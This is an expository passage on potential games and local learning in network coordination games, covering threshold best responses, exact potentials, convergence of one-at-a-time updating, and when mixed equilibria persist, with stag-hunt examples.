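# Potential Games and the Convergence of Local Learning on Networks

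## Coordination games on a network and what it means for play to settle

A potential game is a game in which a single function of all players' actions, called the potential, changes in step with a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. Coordination on a network is among the best-studied examples. Colleagues who exchange documents, for instance, want compatible software, and each cares far more about what their neighbours in the network, the few people they exchange documents with, are using than about the market as a whole. Each can see what their neighbours use now and switch if switching would raise their payoff. But the neighbours are doing the same, so a choice that was right when it was made may later be wrong, and it is not obvious whether the switching ever stops or which software each person will end up using. To answer this, the theory builds on a game with two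 players and two actions.

### Two players, two actions

Each player chooses action 1 or action 0. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **I play 1** | a | c |
| **I play 0** | d | b |

Assume that a exceeds d and b exceeds c. Each player then always does better by matching the other, so this is a coordination game. Both matched outcomes are equilibria, since neither player gains by switching alone.

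Suppose a player expects the other to choose 1 with probability p. Action 1 yields pa + (1 − p)c on average and action 0 yields pd + (1 − p)b. Action 1 is at least as good when p(a − d) ≥ (1 − p)(b − c), and solving for p gives p ≥ q, with

q = (b − c) / ((a − d) + (b − c)).

This q is the threshold. A player loses b − c by playing 1 against a 0, and a − d by playing 0 against a 1, so q is high when the first loss is larger than the second.

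In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Let a shared stag be worth a = 5 to each hunter, a hare b = d = 3, and waiting alone for the stag c = 0. Then q = 3/(2 + 3) = 3/5. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action expects 2.5 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and so hunts the hare. Game theorists call the best response to even odds the risk-dominant action, which is action 1 if q is below one half and action 0 if q is above. But the stag outcome is payoff-dominant, because both hunters would rather get 5 than 3. This conflict between the two criteria recurs in much of the literature that Weidenholzer (2010) surveys in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*. Raising c from 0 to 2 removes the conflict without changing the payoffs for matching actions, because q drops to 1/3 and the stag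 becomes risk-dominant as well.

Payoff dominance depends on whether a exceeds b, which q does not determine. Subtracting 3 from both a and d in the original game leaves 2 for a shared stag and 0 for hunting hare while the other waits for the stag. The threshold is still 3/5, because it depends only on differences within a column, but hunting hare together now gives the higher payoff. Knowing every best response in a game is therefore not enough to tell which outcome is better for the players.

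### From one pair to a network

The game now has many players on a network. The degree of player i, written d_i, is the number of neighbours that player has, and is unrelated to the payoff d. A network is regular if all players have the same degree and irregular otherwise. Links run both ways, so if my action matters to you, yours matters to me. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, notes that this symmetry is a substantive assumption on which many of his results depend. The potential depends on it too.

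Each player picks one action, uses it with all neighbours, and receives the sum of the payoffs from those links. The restriction to one action makes the problem interesting because, if players could choose a different action for each neighbour, the network game would split into independent two-player games.

Write n_i for the number of i's neighbours who play 1. Action 1 pays i a total of n_i a + (d_i − n_i)c, and action 0 pays n_i d + (d_i − n_i)b. The gain from choosing 1 over 0 is therefore

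n_i(a − d) − (d_i − n_i)(b − c) = ((a − d) + (b − c)) × (n_i − q d_i).

The first factor on the right is positive and the same for everyone, so the sign of n_i − q d_i determines which action has the higher payoff. A player's best response, the action with the highest payoff given the neighbours' current actions, is 1 when the share of neighbours playing 1 is above q and 0 when it is below. Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012), in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks*, prove the same rule when each player has their own threshold.

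In the stag hunt, where q = 3/5, a hunter with two neighbours needs both to hunt the stag in order to prefer hunting it too. A hunter with three neighbours needs two, and a hunter with four needs three. A hunter with five neighbours is indifferent when exactly three of them hunt the stag. Morris breaks such ties in favour of action 1, and Adam and colleagues break them the other way. The choice seldom matters, because a tie requires q d_i to be a whole number. The simplest convention is that an indifferent player keeps their current action.

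Since only the gain from switching affects behaviour, the payoffs can shrink to a standard form. Divide by the common factor, set the payoff of action 0 to zero, and let x_i be i's action:

u_i = x_i(n_i − q d_i).

Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, use exactly this payoff and interpret q as the difficulty of a joint task. Dall'Asta (2021), in *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, uses a payoff that is larger by q d_i, a constant that i's choice does not affect, and also lets q differ between players. Morris reduces the game differently, with a payoff of q when both players choose 0, 1 − q when both choose 1, and 0 when their choices differ. On a single link, the versions compare as follows for the stag hunt.

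| Version | Both play 1 | Both play 0 | 1 against 0 | 0 against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stag hunt | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Morris's reduction | 2/5 | 3/5 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard form | 2/5 | 0 | −3/5 | 0 |

All three have the same threshold, and the gains from switching in the first row are five times those in the others. But they differ in which matched outcome pays more. In the standard form it is always the outcome where everyone plays 1, and in Morris's version it is always the risk-dominant one. Both rankings are artefacts of the reduction, so judging whether the players have reached a good outcome requires going back to a and b.

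### Equilibria and improvement paths

A state of the network lists every player's action. It is an equilibrium if no single player gains by switching, which in the standard form means n_i ≥ q d_i for everyone playing 1 and n_i ≤ q d_i for everyone playing 0. The states where everyone plays 1 and where everyone plays 0 are always equilibria.

Other states may also be equilibria. Suppose six players form two triangles, A-B-C and D-E-F, with one link between C and D, and q is still 3/5. The first triangle plays 1 and the second plays 0. A and B have only neighbours who play 1. Two of C's three neighbours play 1, which is above the threshold of 3 × 3/5 = 1.8. Only one of D's three neighbours plays 1, which is below it, and none of E's or F's do. Nobody wants to switch, so the two conventions coexist. Such states can be extremely common on large random networks. Dall'Asta finds cases where the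 number of equilibria with low or middling coordination grows exponentially with the number of players, and where best-response play gets stuck among them.

An improvement path is a sequence of single-player switches, each of which raises the switching player's payoff. An improving switch is always the best one available when there are only two actions, but not necessarily when there are more. The order of moves can determine where play stops, even when the starting state and the rule are the same. Suppose the six players start with only A and B on 1. A and B each have one neighbour on 1 and need two, so either would gain by switching to 0. C has two neighbours on 1 and would gain by switching to 1. If C moves first, the triangle is complete and play stops in the split state just described. If A moves first, B has no neighbours left on 1 and also switches to 0, C no longer has a reason to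 switch, and play stops with everyone on 0.

### Who updates, and when

The order of moves is thus part of the model. Wang and colleagues draw one player at random at each step, and only that player may change action. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, gives each player an alarm clock that rings at random moments. Two clocks never ring at the same instant, so players again update one at a time.

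Morris, like Adam and colleagues, has all players update at once, each responding to what the neighbours did in the previous period. Even with two players, this can lead to a different outcome from updating in turn. If two neighbours start on different actions, 0 and 1, and take turns, the first to move matches the other and play stops. If they move together, each switches to the action the other has just played, and they swap for ever. Adam and colleagues prove that simultaneous updating on a finite network always ends in either a fixed state or a cycle of two states.

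A third possibility is that a random subset of players updates each period. The swapping pair then eventually leaves its cycle, because at some point only one of them moves.

All these players are short-sighted. They respond to what their neighbours are doing now or did last, and do not try to predict what the neighbours will do next.

### Four meanings of settling

"Play settles down" can mean at least four things, and a theorem that delivers one of them may say nothing about another.

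Saying that play settles can mean that every improvement path ends. Whatever the starting state and whatever order the players move in, they run out of improving switches after finitely many steps, and the state where they stop is an equilibrium. Coordination games on a network with two-way links have this property because they have a potential.

A weaker property, called weak acyclicity, is that from every state some improvement path ends, though others may go on forever. For example, three players sit around a table, and each wants only to match the person on the left. One plays 1 and the other two play 0. The person to the right of the lone 1 gains by switching to 1. The original player, whose left neighbor plays 0, then gains by switching to 0. There is again a single 1, one seat to the right, and the players can repeat this forever. If the lone player had switched first, all three would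 have been playing 0 and play would have stopped. *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* includes in this class all games in which players move in turn and see every earlier move. Sequences of best-response switches can cycle in these games too.

Random updating ends with probability 1, even though an endless path exists. At the table, until play stops, two players always want to switch, and one of those two switches ends play. If each is equally likely to be chosen, the probability that play continues after k switches is (1/2)^k, which goes to zero. The same reasoning covers any finite game in which every state has an improvement path that ends. If a random draw of movers follows such a path with probability at least some ε > 0, the probability that play continues after m successive attempts is at most (1 − ε)^m, which also goes to zero.

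Even when play ends with probability 1, where it ends can depend on the order in which players revise. Blume works out a case on a square grid, where each player has four neighbours and, in the present notation, q is below 1/4, so one neighbour playing 1 is enough to make 1 the best response. Suppose a single player starts on 1. If one of the four neighbours revises before that player does, which happens with probability 4/5, the neighbour switches to 1, neither of the two ever switches back, and on a finite grid action 1 spreads to the whole population. If the lone player revises first, action 1 disappears.

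The last meaning of "settle" applies when players make mistakes. Under noisy updating, a player usually picks the better action but sometimes the worse one, so play eventually leaves every equilibrium. Blume writes that the population's behaviour "never really settles down". The share of time that play spends in each state does settle, and as the noise shrinks towards zero, these shares concentrate on a few states. In the game of Wang and colleagues, they concentrate on the state where everybody plays the risk-dominant action. The six players in the game's two triangles could stay split for ever without noise, but with a little noise they will eventually leave the split state. Because the limiting shares describe play over very long periods, they can't be used to work out how soon this will happen.

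### Where the ideas come from

The threshold rule goes back to models of crowds and neighbourhoods from the 1970s. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) adapted an idea from Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation. He imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once enough others have. If the thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, everyone ends up rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by a second person with threshold 2, only one person riots. Everyone in that crowd watches everyone else, though Granovetter also considered what happens when friends count double. In the early 1990s economists began studying the problem with fixed neighbourhoods. Blume studied players on a lattice, first with noisy choice and then with best responses, where the random order of moves was the only source of chance. Ellison (1993), in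 *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, studied how quickly play reaches the risk-dominant outcome when players sometimes make mistakes. A large population in which anyone may meet anyone should eventually reach it, but for any realistic length of time its play depends mostly on its history. When players meet only a few neighbours, risk dominance can determine the outcome much sooner. Morris then asked when an action can spread from a finite group to everyone on an arbitrary network with infinitely many players. Part of his answer is that this cannot happen on any network if q is above one half.

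The idea of a potential came from work on congestion games, in which players choose among shared resources such as roads and the cost of each resource depends only on how many players use it. In 1973 Robert Rosenthal showed that a single function tracks every player's incentive to change in these games, and that an equilibrium in which nobody randomises must therefore exist. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied the function itself in 1996 and named potential games. A game has an exact potential if, whenever one player switches strategy, the function changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. They proved that every finite game with an exact potential has the same structure as some congestion game.

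## How payoffs on separate links add up to one potential function

The network game has an exact potential, even though a switch that helps one player can hurt another. For example, if a hunter gives up the stag for a hare, a neighbour who still hunts the stag may catch nothing. We can derive the potential by finding one for a single link and then summing over all links.

### One link

A link has the value a − d if both players choose 1, b − c if both choose 0, and zero if their actions differ. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) uses the same function with the sign reversed, so a switch that raises a player's payoff lowers the function. Either player can switch while the other plays 0 or 1, so there are four switches to check. The last column gives the change in the stag hunt, where a = 5, b = d = 3 and c = 0.

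| Switch from 0 to 1 | Switcher's payoff | Link value | Change in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player, second on 1 | d to a | 0 to a − d | +2 |
| First player, second on 0 | b to c | b − c to 0 | −3 |
| Second player, first on 1 | d to a | 0 to a − d | +2 |
| Second player, first on 0 | b to c | b − c to 0 | −3 |

A switch from 1 to 0 reverses the sign of both changes. The link value therefore changes with the payoff of whichever player switches, although it equals neither player's payoff. For example, two hunters who catch a stag get 5 each, but the value of their link is 2.

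### Adding up the links

Let Φ be the sum of these values over all links in the network:

Φ = (a − d) × (links with both ends on 1) + (b − c) × (links with both ends on 0).

When player i switches, the links between other players keep their values. On each of i's own links, the value changes by as much as i's payoff from that link. Adding these changes together gives the change in i's total payoff, so

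u_i(after) − u_i(before) = Φ(after) − Φ(before)

for every player, every switch and every choice of actions by the others. A function with this property is an exact potential. It is unique up to an added constant, because single-player switches lead from any state to any other and each one fixes how far the potential must move.

The argument does not depend on how many links each player has, so it holds on irregular networks as well as regular ones. Different links can also carry different games. *Some coordination problems are harder than others* (2023) states the more general result that if the two-player game on each link has a potential, the sum of these potentials is a potential for the network game.

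The potential Φ can be checked on the six hunters from the previous section, who form triangles A-B-C and D-E-F with a link between C and D. Suppose A and B hunt the stag and the rest hunt hare. One link joins two stag hunters and four links join two hare hunters, so Φ = 2 + 12 = 14. If C switches to the stag, C's payoff rises from 9 to 10 and Φ rises to 6 + 9 = 15. If A switches to hare instead, A's payoff rises from 5 to 6 and Φ again rises to 15. B is then the only stag hunter, and switching to hare raises B's payoff from 0 to 6 and Φ from 15 to 21.

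### The standard form and the magnet

Dividing Φ by (a − d) + (b − c) gives each link a value of 1 − q for two 1s, q for two 0s and zero for a mismatch. These are the payoffs in Morris's reduction, so in his version of the game a player's payoff from a link is the link's potential. Subtracting the constant q from every link leaves 1 − 2q, 0 and −q, which are the values of x_i x_j − q(x_i + x_j). In the sum over links, q x_i appears once for each of i's d_i links, and the result is

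P = (links with both ends playing 1) − q × (sum of d_i x_i over all players).

If i switches from 0 to 1, the first term of P rises by n_i and the second subtracts another q d_i. P therefore changes by n_i − q d_i, which is i's gain in the standard form. Wang and colleagues use the same function plus a constant, q times the number of links.

They also rearrange it to find its maximum. Adding up the degrees of all players on 1 counts every link between two of them twice and every mismatched link once. Hence

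P = (1/2 − q) × (sum of d_i x_i) − 1/2 × (number of mismatched links).

The second term reaches its maximum of zero when no link is mismatched. The first term is highest when everyone plays the same action, which is 1 if q is below 1/2 and 0 if q is above 1/2. On a connected network, where a chain of links joins any two players, the potential is therefore highest when everyone plays the risk-dominant action. At q = 1/2, the all-0 and all-1 states tie for the highest potential.

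Physicists know this function in another notation. Write s_i = +1 for action 1 and s_i = −1 for action 0. Substituting x_i = (1 + s_i)/2 gives

P = 1/4 × (sum of s_i s_j over links) + (1 − 2q)/4 × (sum of d_i s_i over players) + a constant.

This is the Ising model of magnetism, in which each atom's magnetic moment, or spin, points up or down. The first sum is the coupling, which favours neighbours pointing the same way, and the second is an external field, which favours one direction. *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the magnet's energy as minus the potential. At q = 1/2 there is no field, and at any other q the field on a player is proportional to that player's degree. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012) places the magnet and the coordination game in one class, in which every link is a two-player potential game and players each use the same action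 on all their links.

Szabó and Borsos (2015), in *Evolutionary potential games on lattices*, arrive at the Ising form by splitting the payoff table into parts. For the stag hunt, player i's payoff from a link with j comes out as

11/4 + (5/4)s_j − (1/4)s_i + (5/4)s_i s_j.

The constant and the term in s_j don't affect i's decision, because i's action cannot change them. The remaining terms are i's own leaning towards the hare and the benefit of matching. The link potential, (5/4)s_i s_j − (1/4)(s_i + s_j), includes the matching term once and the leaning term once for each player.

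### A test for whether a potential exists

The derivation so far started from a guessed function, but Monderer and Shapley found a way to test whether a game has an exact potential without guessing one. Consider a cycle in which two players change their actions while everyone else's stay fixed. The first player switches, then the second, then the first switches back, and then the second switches back. A game has an exact potential if and only if, for every such cycle, the payoff changes of the player who moves at each step sum to zero.

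If a game has a potential, the payoff changes around any four-step cycle sum to zero, because the potential returns to its starting value when the state does. Conversely, if the changes sum to zero around every four-step cycle, they also do so around longer closed routes, which break up into four-step cycles. The total payoff change between two states is then the same along every route and can serve as the difference in potential. Szabó and Borsos compare this with Kirchhoff's law, under which the voltage changes around a closed loop in an electrical circuit sum to zero.

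In the stag hunt, suppose two hunters both start by hunting hare. The first switches to stag and loses 3, then the second switches too and gains 2. The first goes back to hare and loses 2, and the second follows and gains 3. These four changes in the moving hunter's payoff sum to zero.

The same calculation works for any link with two actions. Let g_i be player i's gain from choosing 1 over 0 while j plays 0. The interaction weight k_ij is the amount by which this gain rises when j switches to 1. Starting from both on 0, the four changes are

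g_i, then g_j + k_ji, then −(g_i + k_ij), then −g_j,

and they add up to k_ji − k_ij. The test therefore reduces to k_ij = k_ji: each player's action must shift the other's incentive by the same amount. The players' own leanings, g_i and g_j, cancel and may differ freely. Six players with two actions each have 240 four-step cycles, but when payoffs add up over links, the two triangles need only one equation for each of their seven links. Two players without a link pass automatically, since both of their weights are zero. The three players round a table in the previous section fail, because each responds to the person on the left, who does not respond in return.

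The weights on a link can be equal even when both players want to differ. In *Graphical Potential Games*, Babichenko and Tamuz (2014) colour some links blue and the rest red. A player earns 1 for each blue neighbour who makes the same choice and loses 1 for each red neighbour who does. The interaction weight is +2 in both directions on a blue link and −2 in both directions on a red one, so the game has an exact potential. It equals the number of blue links with matching ends minus the number of red links with matching ends. This potential exists even if the players cannot all have what they want. In a triangle of red links, at least two of the three players must choose the same action, so the potential never exceeds −1, but when a player switches, it still changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. If one player on a link wants to match and the other wants to differ, the weights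 are +2 and −2, and no exact potential exists.

Szabó and Borsos show that every symmetric two-action game, meaning one that treats both players alike, has a potential. They also show that a symmetric game with three actions must meet a further condition to have one. Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric but violates this condition, so it has no potential.

Some games that fail the exact test still come close enough for a potential to be useful. A weighted potential satisfies

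u_i(after) − u_i(before) = w_i × (P(after) − P(before)),

where w_i is a positive constant belonging to player i. An improvement for i still raises P, but the size of the rise no longer equals i's gain. An exact potential is the case where every w_i is 1. With payoffs averaged over neighbours, for example, w_i is 1/d_i.

Removing one link can leave a game with a weighted potential but no exact one. In a game from Arditti, Como and Fagnani (2020), *Separable Games*, players earn 1 if they match all their neighbours and nothing otherwise. On a ring, a player's gain from choosing 1 over 0 is 1 if both neighbours play 1, −1 if both play 0, and zero if they differ. This equals n_i − 1, the standard form with q = 1/2, so P is an exact potential. Cutting one link turns the ring into a line. A player at the end now has only one neighbour, whose switch changes the end player's gain by 2, while the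 end player's switch changes the neighbour's gain by only 1. As Arditti and colleagues point out, the game on the line has no exact potential. But P with q = 1/2 is still a weighted potential, with weight 2 for the two end players and 1 for everyone between them.

### The potential is not total welfare

The potential does not measure how well the players are doing together, even though it rises with each player's gain. The example of the six stag hunters shows why.

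| State | Potential Φ | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All hunt the stag | 14 | 70 |
| A, B, C hunt the stag and D, E, F hare | 15 | 51 |
| All hunt hare | 21 | 42 |

The two columns rank the states in opposite orders. The state that maximizes the potential gives every hunter 3 per link, although another state would give each of them 5.

The difference arises because the potential does not count a switch's effect on the neighbours. In the state where only A and B hunt the stag, if C joins them, C gains 1 and A and B gain 5 each, so the total payoff rises by 11. If A leaves instead, A also gains 1, but B loses 5, so the total falls by 4. Φ rises by 1 in both cases. Part of the effect on neighbours comes from the term (5/4)s_j in the formula for hunter i's payoff. The potential omits this term because it depends only on j's choice.

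The potential is higher in the risk-dominant uniform state, while total payoff is higher in the payoff-dominant one. *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* (2010) describes games in which these two states differ as stag hunts. Which uniform state has the higher potential also depends on payoffs that no one receives in either state. For example, raising c from 0 to 2 leaves the potential of the six hunters at 14 when all hunt stag but lowers it from 21 to 7 when all hunt hare.

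The prisoner's dilemma has a potential because it is a symmetric two-action game. The potential is highest at mutual defection, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. *Some coordination problems are harder than others* therefore treats finding the state with the highest welfare, the equilibrium with the highest welfare and the state with the highest potential as separate problems.

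Potential and welfare do agree in one special case, when c = d, because the two players on a link then always receive equal payoffs. Arditti and colleagues use payoffs of this kind, and their potential is half the total payoff. When a player changes action and raises their own payoff, their neighbours' combined payoff rises by the same amount.

### From a potential back to the network

So far, the payoffs and the potential have all been sums over links, but payoffs can depend on neighbours in other ways. Suppose three friends, all linked to one another, each earn 1 if all three join a group chat and 0 otherwise. Their game has the potential x_A x_B x_C, where each x is 1 if that friend joins and 0 if not. This product can't be written as a sum of functions that each depend on only two friends' choices.

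Babichenko and Tamuz show how far such possibilities extend. A clique is a set of players who all have links to one another, and it is maximal if no further player has links to all of them. Take any game that has an exact potential and in which each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of their neighbours. Its potential must be a sum of terms, one for each maximal clique, where each term depends only on the actions of that clique's members. The maximal cliques in the network of six are A-B-C, D-E-F and the pair C-D. Any potential on that network therefore has the form

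f(x_A, x_B, x_C) + g(x_C, x_D) + h(x_D, x_E, x_F),

whatever the game may be. No term can join A's action with E's.

The proof turns the potential into a probability distribution. Give each state a probability proportional to the exponential of its potential, and consider two players, i and j, who have no link. Since j's action does not affect what i gains by switching, it cannot affect how much the potential changes when i switches. With everyone else's actions fixed, this means

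Φ(1, 1) + Φ(0, 0) = Φ(1, 0) + Φ(0, 1),

where the entries are the actions of i and j. Taking exponentials turns the sums into products:

Pr(1, 1) × Pr(0, 0) = Pr(1, 0) × Pr(0, 1).

This is the condition for two binary variables to be independent. Once the actions of all the others are known, i's action carries no information about j's. (With more than two actions, the same argument applies to each pair of alternatives.)

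If a distribution has this property for every unlinked pair and gives every state positive probability, it is a positive Markov random field on the network. By the Hammersley-Clifford theorem, any such distribution is a product of factors, one for each maximal clique. Taking logarithms turns the product back into a sum, which is the potential.

Ortiz (2015), in a separate note also titled *Graphical Potential Games*, reached the decomposition independently and extended it to weighted potentials. His result implies that in networks without triangles, such as trees and square grids, a player's gain from switching must be a sum of separate contributions from the neighbours, because the largest cliques are single links. The rule that rewards players only for matching all their neighbours violates this requirement on a grid. For a player with four neighbours, the gain from choosing 1 over 0 is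 zero when one, two or three of them play 1, and 1 when all four do. The game therefore has neither an exact nor a weighted potential on a grid, even though it has an exact one on a ring.

Arditti and colleagues prove the clique result without the Hammersley-Clifford theorem and then derive that theorem from it. They also sharpen the result by showing that if payoffs add up over pairs, the potential does too, even on a network full of triangles, where the clique result alone would allow terms involving more than two players. They further show that in any game with an exact potential, if j's action affects what i gains by switching, then i's action affects what j gains by switching.

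Babichenko and Tamuz show that each player's payoff is the sum of the potential's terms for the cliques that player belongs to, plus any function of the neighbours' actions, so the potential does not determine the payoffs.

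## Why updating one player at a time stops, and in which states

When one player on a network switches action, the potential P changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Players who take turns improving their payoffs must therefore eventually stop, and they stop at an equilibrium, though they may not all choose the same action there.

### The proof

Every switch on an improvement path raises the switching player's payoff, so it raises P by the same amount. Play can never return to an earlier state, because P would have to fall back to its earlier value. With two actions each, n players have only 2^n possible states (64 for six players), so the path must end. It can end only in a state where no player can gain by switching, which is an equilibrium.

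This argument holds for any order of moves, as long as players move one at a time, switch only when they gain, and eventually get a turn if they keep wanting to switch. The proof allows for up to 2^n − 1 switches, but the actual number is usually far smaller.

The proof that updating stops requires a finite number of states, because with infinitely many the potential can rise for ever without repeating a value. For example, suppose there are infinitely many players on a line, q is below one half, and two neighbours start on 1 while everyone else starts on 0. The player next to the pair gains by switching to 1, then the next player does, and the switching never ends. Babichenko and Tamuz show that what happens to a single player on an infinite network depends on the network's shape. If the number of players within k steps of anyone grows more slowly than exponentially in k, as it does on a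 line, each player still switches only finitely often.

### Equilibria are the local peaks of the potential

A player gains by switching if and only if the switch raises P. A state is therefore an equilibrium exactly when it is a local maximum of P, meaning that none of the n states one switch away has a higher P. The state with the highest P overall is a local maximum, so at least one equilibrium always exists.

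At q = 1/2, P is minus half the number of mismatched links, so its peaks are local minima of that number. *Structured Coordination Games on Planar Graphs* (McAlister, 2026) describes these equilibria as local versions of a minimum cut, which divides the network with as few links as possible between the parts. Moving any one player to the other side does not reduce the number of links between the sides, although moving several players at once might.

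The two triangles from the first section, A-B-C and D-E-F with a link between C and D, show how play can leave a mixed state or stay there. At the start, A, B and C play 1, and D, E and F play 0. The table shows P as D, E and F switch to 1 in turn.

| Players on 1 | Links with both ends on 1 | Sum of their degrees | P at q = 0.3 | P at q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
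| A, B, C, D | 4 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 5 | 12 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| All six | 7 | 14 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

At q = 0.3, D needs 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 neighbours on 1 and has one, so D gains 0.1 by switching. E then gains 0.4 and F gains 1.4, and everyone ends on 1. Each switch raises P by the gain of the player who switches.

At q = 0.4, D needs 1.2 neighbours on 1 but still has only one, so D would lose 0.2 by switching. No other player would gain by switching either, so the split lasts, as it did at q = 3/5. The mixed state has P = 0.2, between 0 for the all-0 state and 1.4 for the all-1 state. If D switched, E and F would both gain by following, and P would end up much higher. But D's switch would lower P at first, so D does not make it.

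### What ties do

An indifferent player can move play out of an equilibrium without lowering its own payoff. If q is exactly 1/3, D needs one neighbour on 1 to be indifferent, and it has one. Switching changes neither D's payoff nor P, which stays at 2/3. If D does switch, E gains 1/3 by following, F then gains 4/3, and the whole network ends on 1.

Ties can also keep play going forever. Suppose we replace the link between C and D with a seventh player, G, who is linked to both, and set q to 1/2. The first triangle plays 1 and the second plays 0. C and D each have two neighbours in their own triangle who match them, so neither moves whatever G does. G always has one neighbour on each action, so its two actions are tied. If G tosses a coin each time, it keeps switching forever while P stays at −1/2. P can still rise only finitely many times, but the proof doesn't limit the number of switches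 that leave P unchanged.

Physicists meet this problem in the Ising magnet at zero temperature, where a spin flips if that lowers the energy and usually flips with probability 1/2 if the energy would stay the same. In the terms used here, these are best responses at q = 1/2 with random tie-breaking. In *Zero-Temperature Freezing in 3d Kinetic Ising Model*, Olejarz, Krapivsky and Redner (2010) studied a cubic lattice, where each spin has six neighbours and can have three pointing up and three pointing down. The lattice almost never stopped changing, because some spins, which they call blinkers, could keep flipping without changing the energy. Long periods of such flips alternated with rare flips that lowered the energy. *Zero-temperature stochastic Ising model on one-dimensional quasi-transitive graphs* (2026) treats networks that extend in one direction with a repeating structure, and proves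 that a set of blinkers keeps returning both to the state where they all point up and to the state where they all point down.

A player with an odd number of neighbours cannot face a tie at q = 1/2. Each vertex of a hypercube has as many neighbours as the hypercube has dimensions, so ties can occur only in even dimensions. *Zero Temperature Dynamics of Ising Systems on Hypercubes* (2025) finds blinkers only in those dimensions.

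The usual remedy is to have indifferent players keep their current action. *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks* (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2021) builds this into its updating rule. Morris's convention, that an indifferent player chooses 1, also works. Switches that leave P unchanged then go only from 0 to 1, so at most n can happen in a row before P rises or play stops. The choice of convention can affect the outcome. At q = 1/3, the triangles stay split if D keeps its current action, but everyone ends on 1 if D must choose 1.

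### Groups that can keep their own action

A mixed state lasts if enough of each player's neighbours make the same choice as that player. Morris calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of their neighbours inside the group. A player on 1 gains nothing by switching if at least a share q of their neighbours play 1, and a player on 0 gains nothing by switching if at least a share 1 − q play 0. A state is therefore an equilibrium exactly when the group on 1 is q-cohesive and the group on 0 is (1 − q)-cohesive.

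A group's cohesion depends only on the member with the smallest share of its neighbours inside the group. In the two triangles, A, B, E and F have all their neighbours inside their own triangle, while C and D have two out of three, so both triangles are 2/3-cohesive and no more. The triangle playing 1 lasts if q is at most 2/3, and the triangle playing 0 lasts if 1 − q is at most 2/3. The split is therefore an equilibrium for every q from 1/3 to 2/3, which includes 0.4 but not 0.3.

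On an infinite line, any group other than the whole population has a member with a neighbour outside it, so no such group is more than 1/2-cohesive. Two actions can then coexist only if q and 1 − q are both at most 1/2, which requires q = 1/2. On a square grid, suppose everyone on one side of a straight border plays 1 and everyone on the other side plays 0. Each player along the border has three of their four neighbours on their own side, so the border can stay where it is for any q from 1/4 to 3/4.

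Morris connects these ranges to how an action spreads from a small group. Let ξ be the highest q at which action 1 can spread from some finite group to everyone on an infinite network. This threshold is 1/2 on the line and 1/4 on the grid. Morris proves that if the number of players within k steps of any given player grows more slowly than exponentially in k, a mixed equilibrium exists for every q from ξ to 1 − ξ. Since ξ is never above 1/2, such a network always has a mixed equilibrium at q = 1/2.

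### When only agreement can last

Some finite networks have no mixed equilibrium at any q. In a complete network, where everyone has a link to everyone else, suppose m of the n players are on 1 and the rest are on 0. Each player on 1 sees m − 1 others on 1, and stays only if m − 1 ≥ q(n − 1). Each player on 0 sees m players on 1, and stays only if m ≤ q(n − 1). These conditions cannot both hold, because together they require m − 1 ≥ m.

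Arditti and colleagues show that full agreement is the only kind of equilibrium if and only if the players cannot be divided into two non-empty groups, one q-cohesive and the other (1 − q)-cohesive. In other words, whenever both actions are in use, at least one player strictly gains by switching. Their result also covers players with different thresholds and links of different strengths, including one-way links.

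The two triangles satisfy the condition at q = 0.3. Nobody has more than three neighbours, so one neighbour on 1 is enough to make any player prefer 1. Since the network is connected, any mixed state has a player on 0 next to a player on 1, and the player on 0 gains by switching. By the ascent argument, the players therefore reach agreement from every start and in every order of moves. Arditti and colleagues add that when only agreement can last, every start has an improvement path to agreement in which all switches go in the same direction.

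A ring satisfies the condition for every q except 1/2. A player whose two neighbours both play the other action gains by switching. Otherwise, where a run of 1s meets a run of 0s, each of the two players at the border has one neighbour playing 1 and one playing 0. If q is below 1/2, the border player on 0 gains by switching, and if q is above 1/2, the border player on 1 gains by switching. At exactly 1/2 neither gains, so runs of two or more players can last.

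McAlister gives the smallest case, a ring of four players split into two neighbouring pairs. The split is an equilibrium, but every player in it is indifferent. A common way to find communities in a network is to maximise modularity, a score that favours groups with more internal links than chance would give them. This method leaves the ring undivided. McAlister conjectures that whenever the method leaves a network undivided, any mixed equilibrium has at least one indifferent player.

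Graph theorists call mixed equilibria at q = 1/2 internal partitions. An internal partition divides a network into two non-empty groups so that everyone has at least as many neighbours in their own group as in the other. *Asymptotically Almost Every 2r-regular Graph has an Internal Partition* (2017) states that only three connected networks lack one among those where everyone has three neighbours or everyone has four. Two are the complete networks of four and five players. The third has two sets of three players, with each player linked to everyone in the other set and no one in their own. In the same paper, Linial and Louis also prove that if everyone has the same fixed, even number of neighbours, the share of networks with an internal partition approaches one as the number of players grows. *Bisection width, max-cut and internal partitions of 5-regular graphs* (2025) reports that when everyone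 has six neighbours, every network with at least twelve players has an internal partition.

Even networks without a mixed equilibrium come close to having one. *Internal Partitions of Regular Graphs* (2013) cites Michael Stiebitz's result that, for every q between 0 and 1, any network can be divided into two non-empty groups in which each player is at most one link short of the number they need to stay in their group.

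### How many equilibria there can be

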